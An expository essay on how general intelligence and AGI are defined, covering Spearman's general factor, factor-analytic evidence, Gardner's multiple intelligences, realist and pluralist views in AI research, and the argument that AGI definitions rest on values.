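# Defining General Intelligence: Is the Disagreement about Values or about How Abilities Are Structured?

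## What people disagree about when they define general intelligence

General intelligence usually means whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine do well at many kinds of mental task rather than just one. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones, and he proposed that a single ability was responsible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a newer idea. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the champion Garry Kasparov, and some researchers worried that their field was settling for machines that could do only one thing.

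People in both fields still define the phrase in ways that don't fit together. Six definitions, in order of date, give a fair idea of the spread:

- Psychologists in Spearman's tradition start from the way test scores correlate. Some of them identify general intelligence with the general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that summarises the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who called intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance".
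- Legg and Hutter, who are computer scientists, wanted a definition that would cover any creature or machine. Theirs is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A recent review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), ranks it among the definitions closest to consensus.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter of 2018 that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
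- Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the more intelligent is the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice to get there.
- Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of levels in 2023, running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and an "Expert" one at the 90th.
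- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They check this with ten groups of abilities, which they take from a standard psychological catalogue of what human minds can do.

These six definitions are hard to treat as attempts to measure one thing. Applying OpenAI's definition requires looking at jobs, while applying Chollet's requires looking at how a system learned, which may have nothing to do with jobs.

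The definitions conflict even when applied to people. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. On one view the answer may well be yes, because the child learns and adapts quickly. But the child lacks knowledge, makes mistakes that an adult would avoid, and falls far short of the well-educated-adult standard.

For machines, GPT-4 is a good test case because several groups of researchers judged it. In 2023, when it was OpenAI's leading model, Microsoft researchers announced that it showed "sparks" of AGI. DeepMind's team placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", the first level above no AI at all. According to Scientific American, a system at that level does at least as well as an untrained person across many kinds of mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI. They scored its successor, GPT-5, at 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in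 reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Both models are now old, but researchers could reach these different verdicts on GPT-4 without disputing any of its answers.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, does this more systematically. The study uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can be established under a definition based on task performance, if one accepts the choice of tasks, but not under DeepMind's levels, the human-abilities battery or Chollet's approach. Under the economic definition, it can't be judged without evidence that machines are replacing workers across all occupations. One weakness of the study is that one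 person did all the sorting and scoring. Another is that the evidence for different definitions comes from different systems. The evidence for Chollet's approach comes from entries in a 2025 puzzle competition, where the best solved 24% of the hidden problems, while the human-abilities evidence comes from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The study therefore compares different systems from the same period, and the case of GPT-4 is a cleaner example.

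Systems with similar skill on a single benchmark can also differ in efficiency. Chollet built a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC to test his definition. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Someone who judged them by accuracy alone would rate them as equals. The survey compares cost with performance, which is only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. The newest version of the benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), includes efficiency in the score. An AI enters game-like environments that it has never seen, and the developers count its moves. To beat the benchmark, it must solve the environments in as few moves as people do, averaged over all the private ones.

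### Two meanings of "general"

These comparisons have so far left out the general factor because it can be found only in a group, not in a single system. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, while people who argue about AGI usually mean the number of abilities a system has. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, where they treat *g* as a feature of a population sample that does not measure how general any one member is.

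"General" has two meanings. *Breadth* is how many kinds of task one system can do. *Correlation of abilities* means that systems that are better than their peers at one task tend to be better at the others too. Either can exist without the other, as some invented systems show. Their scores are out of 100, and 50 is a pass.

| System | Translation | Arithmetic | Route planning | Tasks passed | Average |
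|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (identical) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 3 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 3 | 90 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 70 | 3 | 77 |
| F | 70 | 90 | 70 | 3 | 77 |
| G | 70 | 70 | 90 | 3 | 77 |
| H | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| I | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| J | 10 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

We treat A to C, D to G and H to J as three separate populations. A *correlation* describes how far two sets of scores move together. To calculate it, we multiply each system's distance from the group average on one test by its distance from the average on the other, and add up the results. We then divide by a quantity that reflects how spread out the scores are, which keeps the answer between −1 and 1. H, I and J score 4 below, exactly at, and 4 above the average on every test, so each pair of tests has a correlation of 1, even though none of the three systems can do anything properly.

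For A, B and C, every distance from the average is zero, so the correlation calculation gives zero divided by zero. The correlation is therefore undefined, and there is no general factor in a population where every member can do everything on the list.

Identical systems are an extreme case, but D to G differ from one another and still pass all three tests. Multiplying each system's distance from the average in translation by its distance from the average in arithmetic gives 100, −100, −100 and 100, which add up to zero. The other two pairs of tests also give zero. So you can't predict whether one of these systems is above average at arithmetic from whether it is above average at translation.

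A *factor* is a single number per test-taker that summarizes several scores. Statisticians choose it to preserve as much as possible of the differences among test-takers. For H, I and J, one number preserves all of them, because you can work out the rest of a system's row from its score on one test. For D to G, the best single number captures only a third of the variation, no more than one of the three tests would capture alone. Human test scores lie in between. Krakauer says that one dimension typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, he expects that all the results would correlate and that statistical analysis would reveal a "physical *g* factor". Something like lung capacity might explain part of it.

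The last column of the table is a *composite score*, the weighted sum of the test scores, here with equal weights. You can compute one for any set of scores, including those of D to G, which have no general factor, and those of A to C, which don't vary. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is also a composite, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. GPT-5's 57% is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3. The sum is meaningful as a summary of a checklist, but it is not evidence that a single ability produced the ten numbers, or that the ten would correlate across a few hundred models.

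These are easy to confuse. Strong correlations among AI benchmark scores don't show that any AI system is broad, and a model could pass a hundred different exams even if no general factor exists.

Breadth is also a problem, because it always means breadth up to some standard. H, I and J came out as narrow only because the pass mark was 50, and with a pass mark of 2 they would have passed everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented agents. Each faces six tasks of four items and gets 15 of the 24 items right. The first agent scores something on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks like the generalist. The researchers then sort the items by difficulty and by subject. The second agent is reliable on easy items and does much worse on harder ones. The apparent generalist is inconsistent at every level of difficulty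 and gets every item in one subject wrong. The researchers conclude that an agent is fully general if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty. By this definition, an assistant that can do a very wide range of simple things would be highly general without being very capable.

Morris and colleagues, who proposed DeepMind's levels, did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, as Scientific American noted. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five grades of breadth. Google DeepMind has since tried to specify the tasks. Its follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

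### Three kinds of disagreement

When two people give different verdicts on whether a machine is generally intelligent, they may be disagreeing about any of at least three things, all familiar from ordinary life.

Two colleagues who disagree about whether the last train leaves at 11.40 have a *factual* disagreement. At least one of them is wrong, and they can check the timetable to find out who.

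Two parents visit the same two schools and agree about the exam results, the music lessons and the length of the bus ride. They still want different schools, because one of them cares more about music. Their disagreement is *evaluative*, so visiting the schools again won't resolve it.

A Londoner and a New Yorker argue about whether an office is on the first floor. Both know that it is one flight up from the street, which Londoners call the first floor and New Yorkers call the second. Philosophers call this a *verbal* dispute because the two have nothing left to argue about once they notice that they use the term differently.

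Part of the disagreement about general intelligence appears to be factual, so evidence should be able to narrow it. Psychologists broadly accept that people's scores on different tests correlate, but they disagree about why. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a real mental capacity that causes it. Many researchers accept some form of the regularity but deny the capacity. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", and her reason can also be checked. She argues that abilities trade off against each other, and that young children are poor long-term planners because they learn fast and flexibly.

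The age of a dispute is weak evidence that facts can't settle it, though, because gathering enough evidence can take a long time. Spearman proposed his explanation in 1904, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a rival one in 1916, and the question is still open.

In an evaluative dispute, the parties could agree on every score of every system and still disagree about which abilities should count. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) interprets the disagreements about AGI as signs of conflicting values. Even Chollet, who wants a precise and measurable definition, writes that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". The ten equal weights in the AGI score are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritise breadth, but an employer looking for a bookkeeper would be unlikely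 to give hearing as much weight as mathematics. Such disputes end, if they end at all, when people bargain, vote or agree to use different measures for different purposes, or when someone with enough power picks a measure.

If the dispute is verbal, it should end once both sides stop using the phrase "general intelligence" and describe what they mean, without new experiments or changes in anyone's priorities. Legg and Hutter came close to this position in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), where they concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct. OpenAI's use of two different definitions is a small piece of evidence that the dispute is verbal. Its Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A machine that was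 smarter than people but could not act on its own would meet the second definition but not the Charter's, which requires autonomy. This difference could reflect a conflict over values within the company, but loose wording seems more likely.

The "sparks" episode shows how hard it can be to tell these kinds of disagreement apart. Aguilera Briones holds that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. If so, the dispute wasn't about the model's outputs, but it could still have been a factual one about how the model produced them. Mitchell, for instance, objects that standardised exams fail to distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one with flexible abilities, and it is a question of fact which kind GPT-4 was. Aguilera Briones attributes most of the remaining disagreement to values, on the grounds that "intelligence"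 is a word of praise as well as a description. But people who merely used the word differently would have behaved in much the same way.

A disagreement about whether GPT-5 had general intelligence could be about facts, the meaning of a phrase, or what matters. One way to tell which is to show two engineers who disagree the model's ten scores and whatever is known about how it got them. If one of them hadn't realised that it scored zero on memory storage and now changes their mind, the disagreement was factual. If they still disagree, they can restate their views without the phrase "general intelligence". One might say that the model writes and calculates as well as an educated adult, and the other that it can't retain what it learned last week. If each accepts the other's statement and they have nothing left to dispute, they disagreed only about what the phrase means. If they go on to argue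 about whether a machine without lasting memory should count as a success, and whether to spend next year's budget on fixing its memory, they disagree about what matters, and further tests of GPT-5 won't settle that.

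## The case that the dispute is factual: one ability or many

In 1916 the American psychologist Lewis Terman argued that psychologists could measure intelligence before they knew what it was, just as physicists had measured electric currents accurately while they still had badly mistaken ideas about electricity. On this view, researchers should find out how mental abilities relate to one another and then define general intelligence by what they find, rather than demand an agreed definition at the start.

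Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, agreed with Terman that we can measure a current without knowing its nature, but added that we must know which of our instruments is in the circuit. Intelligence testers had not even agreed on which abilities they were measuring. About half the authorities counted memory as part of intelligence, and half did not. The US Army tested nearly two million men without asking them to memorise anything. The psychologist Edward Thorndike included memorising in one of his tests but left it out of a series he helped produce. In 1921 fourteen leading researchers each described intelligence for an American journal, and almost all of their answers differed widely. Spearman concluded that "intelligence" had become "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none".

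Spearman looked for a pattern in the scores instead of trying to define the word "intelligence." The title of his 1904 paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, already stated this plan.

### One factor behind many tests

Spearman's starting idea is that two things determine how well a person does on a test. One is the general factor, *g*, which stays the same for that person on every test. The other is an ability specific to the test, which helps with that test and no other. We put scores, *g* and specific abilities on a scale where the average person has 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. Then:

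score = loading × *g* + weight × specific ability

The *loading* measures how strongly scores on the test correlate with *g*. If the loading is 0.8, the weight on the specific ability is 0.6, because the squares of the two must add to 1 (0.64 + 0.36).

From this we can work out how any two tests should correlate. On such a scale, the correlation is the average across everyone of one score multiplied by the other. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7. Multiplying their equations gives four terms. One is 0.8 × 0.7 × *g*². Each of the other three includes at least one specific ability. Spearman assumed that specific abilities are unrelated to *g* and to each other, so these three terms average zero across many people. The average of *g*² is 1, so the predicted correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

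So the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If we add a set of pattern puzzles with a loading of 0.6 and a memory test with a loading of 0.5, the four loadings fix all six correlations:

| | Vocabulary (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) | Puzzles (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations of the pairs. There are three ways to do this:

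- Vocabulary with arithmetic, and puzzles with memory: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Vocabulary with puzzles, and arithmetic with memory: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- Vocabulary with memory, and arithmetic with puzzles: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The two products are equal because each contains all four loadings, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. Spearman called the difference between two such products a *tetrad difference*. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, every tetrad difference is zero.

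This makes the idea testable, because positive correlations alone would not be enough. Suppose puzzles and memory correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30. All six correlations would still be positive, but no set of four loadings could produce them, because 0.56 × 0.60 is 0.336, twice each of the other two products.

Spearman found real cases of this kind. Pupils' marks in Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated far too strongly to fit the equation, partly because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer than others. Two tests in which people crossed out a letter wherever it appeared on a page also failed to fit, though they differed only in the letter. He concluded that similar tests can share something besides *g*, and he called these shared elements *group factors*. This risks circularity, because a defender of *g* can dismiss any pair of tests that breaks the equation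 as too similar. Spearman's own rule was that two tests count as quite different as long as the equation holds.

Still, the model fit some of his early data well. One table gives the 15 correlations among six measures of school performance, including classics, mathematics and musical pitch. They range from 0.40, between pitch and music, to 0.83, between classics and French. Six loadings, from 0.96 for classics down to 0.65 for music, reproduce all 15 correlations to within 0.06. An exact match should not be expected, because correlations in a sample of pupils always differ somewhat from those in the whole population.

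Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for. In the four-test example, the squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. Their average is about 0.44, so *g* accounts for about 44% of the variation, which is within the range Krakauer gives for human tests. Specific abilities and measurement error account for the rest.

Spearman acknowledged that none of this establishes what *g* is. He compared it to a face-down playing card that a gambler bets on, where the bet is definite even though nobody has seen the card's face. He treated whether *g* deserves the name "intelligence" as a separate question, which researchers could answer only by studying *g*.

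### Does it matter which tests you use?

If Spearman was right, any two tests with the same loading on *g* measure it equally well, whatever their content. He called this the *indifference of the indicator*, and said that "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" would do as well as logic. The argument about whether memory belongs in an intelligence test would then lose most of its importance, because people who disagreed about what to put in their tests would still be measuring the same thing.

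Suppose ten tests each have a loading of 0.6 on *g* and have nothing else in common. Any two of them correlate at only 0.36. But when we add up a person's ten scores, the specific abilities largely cancel out, because someone who is weak in one is often strong in another, while *g* contributes to every score. The total therefore correlates with *g* at 0.92. The total from ten completely different tests with the same loadings would correlate with the first total at 0.85. With 20 tests in each set, the two totals would correlate at 0.92.

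Spearman and his collaborators gave eleven tests to 114 children aged about 12 or 13. After a correction for unreliable measurement, the correlations with *g* were 0.89 for finding opposites, 0.92 for judging how likely a statement was, 0.74 for drawing inferences and 0.79 for recalling a story. These correlations are all high, although the tasks are quite different. But the condition about equal loadings matters, because in another study that Spearman cites, comparing slightly different metronome rates correlated with *g* at just 0.32.

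A better test of the principle is to give the same people several complete *batteries*, sets of tests that belong together, and compare the general factors. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) did this with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with their spouses and other relatives. Over a week, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, with no task appearing in more than one battery. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and word knowledge, and another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and patterns. The third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a well-known IQ test in which people mostly give their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each battery, with its own general factor, and estimated the correlations between the three factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A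 model with a single *g* for all three batteries fitted about as well.

These correlations are between factors, from which the model has removed measurement error and the effects of narrower abilities, so people's total scores on the three batteries would agree less closely. But the result is more informative than those of earlier studies, which extracted *g* from one set of tests by several methods and got nearly identical answers. Johnson and colleagues note that those answers were only examples of a theorem from 1938. If many tests all correlate positively, any two totals that give every test a positive weight will correlate almost perfectly. Comparing different sets of tests avoids this problem.

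*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle. The problem resembles the one with Latin marks, because similar puzzles share more than *g*, and a factor drawn from them alone will include whatever else they share. So the choice of tests hardly matters as long as the tests are varied.

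It is less clear how varied the tests have to be. To save time and avoid duplication, Johnson and colleagues left out some of the tests in the original batteries, including tests of auditory ability, drawing, originality and social perception. They also dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. These decisions may have been sensible, and whether they reflect the researchers' values is a separate question. But the correlations near 1 therefore come from tests that omit several of the abilities critics of IQ tests most want to include.

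### From separate abilities to a hierarchy

Spearman's most important early rival on this factual question was the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1938 he proposed that the mind has seven separate primary abilities, including number, word fluency and spatial ability. He could have been right, in which case scores on a pure test of spatial ability would not have predicted how fluent someone was with words. But when researchers gave people Thurstone's own tests, the scores correlated and produced a strong general factor. Thurstone blamed the tests, arguing that it is very hard to devise one that draws on a single ability. He later accepted that the primary abilities themselves correlate.

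His mathematical methods raised a difficulty that outlasted his theory. More than one set of factors can describe the same correlations. Suppose that two word tests each load at 0.8 on a verbal factor and at 0.3 on a spatial factor, while two spatial tests do the reverse. The two factors are uncorrelated, so we find the correlation between any two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. The word tests correlate with each other at 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73, and with the spatial tests at 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. On this description, there seem to be two separate abilities and no general one.

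But we can get the same figures from a general factor on which all four tests load at 0.778, plus a second factor on which the word tests load at 0.354 and the spatial tests at −0.354. The word tests then correlate with each other at 0.605 + 0.125 = 0.73, and with the spatial tests at 0.605 − 0.125 = 0.48. We can't tell from the correlations alone which description is true, so we need other evidence, such as how abilities develop in childhood or what people lose after brain damage.

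Most researchers now use a hierarchy that includes both Thurstone's abilities and Spearman's factor. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data, in which he sorted abilities into three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities such as spelling or memory span. Groups of narrow abilities that correlate especially strongly form the middle level, which consists of broad abilities such as visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the top level is *g*.

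Psychologists later combined Carroll's scheme with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their AGI score from the resulting Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Unlike Carroll, Cattell and Horn did not believe that a general factor lay beneath the broad abilities, and Horn objected that different batteries produce different general factors. The correlations near 1 are strong evidence against that objection, at least for varied batteries. Carroll did allow that the tests used to derive *g* give it a particular "flavour".

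*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which marked the centenary of Spearman's paper, reports wide consensus on a hierarchy of abilities with general intelligence at the top. Researchers have found a general factor in many countries when they gave people varied, demanding mental tests. The lower levels still matter. Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they warn against treating the other half as noise, because different test batteries can measure much of it reliably too.

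The factor also helps predict how well people do at school and at work, and *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* adds that specific abilities make these predictions more accurate. But predictive success is weaker evidence for *g* than it may seem. Spearman reports that one reasoning test correlated at 0.70 with teachers' estimates of their pupils, but he notes that this is unsurprising, because psychologists had been choosing tests that matched teachers' opinions. Predictions of job performance are less open to that criticism. Still, even a very good prediction doesn't show that a single ability is responsible, because the total of several unrelated abilities could predict success just as well if a job needed all of them.

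### Gardner's eight intelligences

The best-known alternative to *g* today is the theory that the American psychologist Howard Gardner published in 1983. Besides test scores, he drew on studies of brain damage, child development and different cultures, and on savants, people with one extraordinary ability and severe difficulties elsewhere. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, list eight "relatively independent" intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic (telling apart kinds of natural and man-made things), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). They define an intelligence partly by what is "of value in a culture", which is not purely a matter of fact. But they also insist that the theory came entirely from empirical findings, so they and the defenders of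 *g* agree that evidence should count.

Beth Visser tested Gardner's theory in *Beyond g*, which shares its title with an article she wrote with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. She gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. She included nonverbal tests for most of the intelligences so that verbal skill alone would not explain a correlation. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated with general ability. The tests also produced a large general factor, on which a mathematical reasoning test and a naturalistic classification task had the highest loadings. That is awkward for Gardner, because he counts these as different intelligences. But the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

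Gardner and Moran were replying to a different critic, but some of what they say applies here. They object to paper-and-pencil tests and want researchers to assess each intelligence in its natural setting, for example by watching how people move or how they deal with others. This is reasonable, because two short tests can't cover everything someone understands about other people. They also say that correlations between intelligences need not count against the theory, because they may show how the intelligences interact. This is less convincing, because if weak correlations show that the intelligences are independent and strong ones show that they interact, no correlation could be evidence against the theory.

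Gardner and Moran also argue that IQ scores correlate with success at school but much less strongly with success in the real world. They cite Terman's study, which followed children with high IQs for more than 70 years. Few of the children went on to extraordinary success. But extraordinary success is rare in any group, so how often these children achieved it has to be compared with how often similar people with lower scores did.

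Visser's results for music present a harder problem. Someone who already counts musical ability as a form of intelligence can take them as evidence that there is more than one kind, while someone who thinks intelligence is *g* can take them as evidence that musical ability isn't intelligence. Both accept the correlations, so testing another 200 people wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### One intelligence or many in AI

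*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers are divided in a similar way. *Realists* believe that intelligence is a single capacity that any system can have, so we could in principle compare a dolphin, a person and a computer program on one scale. *Pluralists* believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that no common scale exists. Many researchers are in between, and few state their position outright.

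Legg and Hutter's definition is a clear example of realism. Their formula multiplies an agent's expected performance in each possible environment by a weight for that environment, then adds the results into one number. This makes sense only if success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

To support pluralism, Oldenburg and colleagues describe desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can reply that ants and people have found different solutions to the same problem, planning a route. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is a human description of what ants do, and that ants and people are solving different problems.

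Oldenburg and colleagues liken this to the debate over whether *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistic. But realism about AI is a much broader claim than Spearman's. His model describes differences among people, whose brains are similar. It could be right even if ants, octopuses and language models had nothing in common with us or with each other. Likewise, evidence that AI systems all work on different principles would not undermine the human evidence for *g*.

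The two groups also interpret the same trends differently. Larger AI models, trained on more data, have improved steadily across many kinds of task. Realists take this as a sign that the models are converging on a general capacity. The Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 cited its competence in many fields and treated its weakness at planning as a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists think the models are getting better at matching patterns in text that happens to cover many subjects. Melanie Mitchell has argued that success at particular tasks may not be a first step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of such progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Oldenburg and colleagues present these as opposite readings of the same data. The attitudes do differ,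 but the data weren't quite the same, because Mitchell's essay came out two years before GPT-4.

In their view, more data can settle some of these disagreements, while others come from researchers' assumptions. It isn't always obvious which is which. For example, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Realists have taken this for a leap in reasoning, and pluralists for an effect of how people score the tests. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. When accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 3%. When accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, success jumps to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy on each step rose by the same 20 percentage points both times. Researchers can check for this effect by scoring each step separately, whatever they believe about intelligence.

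People who think the dispute is factual would take the same approach to a language model that can pass exams in law, medicine and mathematics. They would want to explain how it does this, whether or not anyone calls it general intelligence. Training may have produced machinery inside the model that it uses for all three subjects, or the model may have learned them more or less separately, from text that covered them all. If the machinery is shared, extra training in mathematics should often improve the model's legal reasoning, and disabling the machinery should damage both. If the model learned the subjects separately, most effects should stay within one subject. The truth may be a mixture, and may differ from model to model. Researchers can investigate this without first agreeing on a definition. If they find shared machinery, they can define general intelligence in machines by pointing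 to it, as Spearman's gambler points to a card.

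## The case that definitions of intelligence express values

Finding that several abilities depend on one underlying capacity might not be enough to define general intelligence. Suppose researchers tested people on holding their breath, whistling and standing on one leg, and found that one capacity explained all three scores. They would have discovered a general factor, but nobody would call it intelligence. We do use that word for whatever explains why people who reason well also tend to have large vocabularies, and one reason may be that we value reasoning and vocabulary. If so, anyone who defines general intelligence as the factor behind a set of test scores has already decided which abilities matter enough to test.

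### A word that describes and praises

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. If you call a prison guard cruel, for example, you report that he made people suffer and you also condemn him for it. The paper compares intelligence with open-mindedness. Calling people open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence, but it is also a compliment.

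When we call a fraudster intelligent, we are still praising the ability, even if we don't approve of the fraud. People who say this often add that someone so clever could have done something better.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a more exact definition of a thick concept, which Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) quote in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*. It has three conditions, and "intelligent" seems to meet them:

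- Facts guide how people apply the concept. Whether a child solved the puzzle bears on whether she is intelligent.
- The concept supports conclusions about what is good or what to do. A school that considers an applicant intelligent has a reason to admit her.
- Interests and values determine what falls under the concept. Algebra counts and whistling doesn't, because we care more about the kind of thing algebra is.

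A defender of *g* would dispute the last condition. On Spearman's view, algebra and vocabulary belong together because scores on them correlate, whatever anyone thinks of either subject. This position is consistent, but Spearman's followers also had to start from a set of tests that somebody chose.

### The argument applied to AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the idea to machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

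1. Intelligence is a thick concept, so calling behaviour intelligent is partly a judgement that it is desirable.
2. Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept must decide where its boundaries lie, and facts alone don't fix them.
3. A definition of AGI draws such a boundary, because it specifies what a machine must be able to do.
4. A definition of AGI also gives engineers a target, and what is worth building is a question of values.
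5. Therefore every definition of AGI depends on values, whether or not the people who wrote it state them.

Step 4 would support the conclusion even if intelligence were a purely descriptive idea. This makes the argument hard to reject for a company that has made AGI its mission. It has less force against a psychologist who wants to measure *g* without building anything.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that people have no agreed definition *because* their values conflict. This doesn't follow, since two people can have the same values and still define AGI differently, for instance if one thinks exam results are a good guide to economic usefulness and the other doesn't. To show that values explain the disagreement, we would need to find that people's definitions differ where their values do.

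Their best evidence is a taxonomy of the choices people make when defining AGI or human-level AI. In the table, "Bostrom" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

| Choice | One answer | A contrasting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes matter? | Economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | A wider range of things that people value (DeepMind's levels) |
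| Must the machine do physical tasks? | Yes, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house | No (DeepMind's levels) |
| Does it matter how the machine works? | Yes, it must have human-like processes or be conscious | No, only results count (DeepMind's levels) |
| Must it be general? | Yes (most people who use the term AGI) | No, if it achieves what human intelligence achieves (Bostrom) |
| Whose intelligence? | One system's, working alone (Chollet) | Also that of a group, such as a firm or all of humanity (Bostrom) |
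| Does it include choosing goals? | No, only achieving them (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, including objecting to bad ones |
| Must we be able to measure it? | Yes (DeepMind's levels) | No (Bostrom) |
| Which tasks come first? | Language | Logic and mathematics |
| Should the definition rely on an analogue of *g*? | Yes (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | No (most others) |

The value judgement is plainest in the first row. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine that could teach any child to read would fail this test unless it also made a large profit. The value judgement is also clear in the row about goals. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine whose only goal was making paperclips could be extremely intelligent. If we count judging which goals are worthwhile as part of intelligence,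 that machine lacks a large part of it. Choosing between these definitions is therefore partly a choice about whether machines should obey or be able to refuse goals they judge not worthwhile.

Other rows have less to do with values. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, and they suggest that a definition should leave it open. One of their objections to using *g*, that correlations alone can't establish a common cause, is also about evidence. Leaving out physical tasks may just reflect that many people use "intelligence" for mental abilities, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that these tasks are no harder to score.

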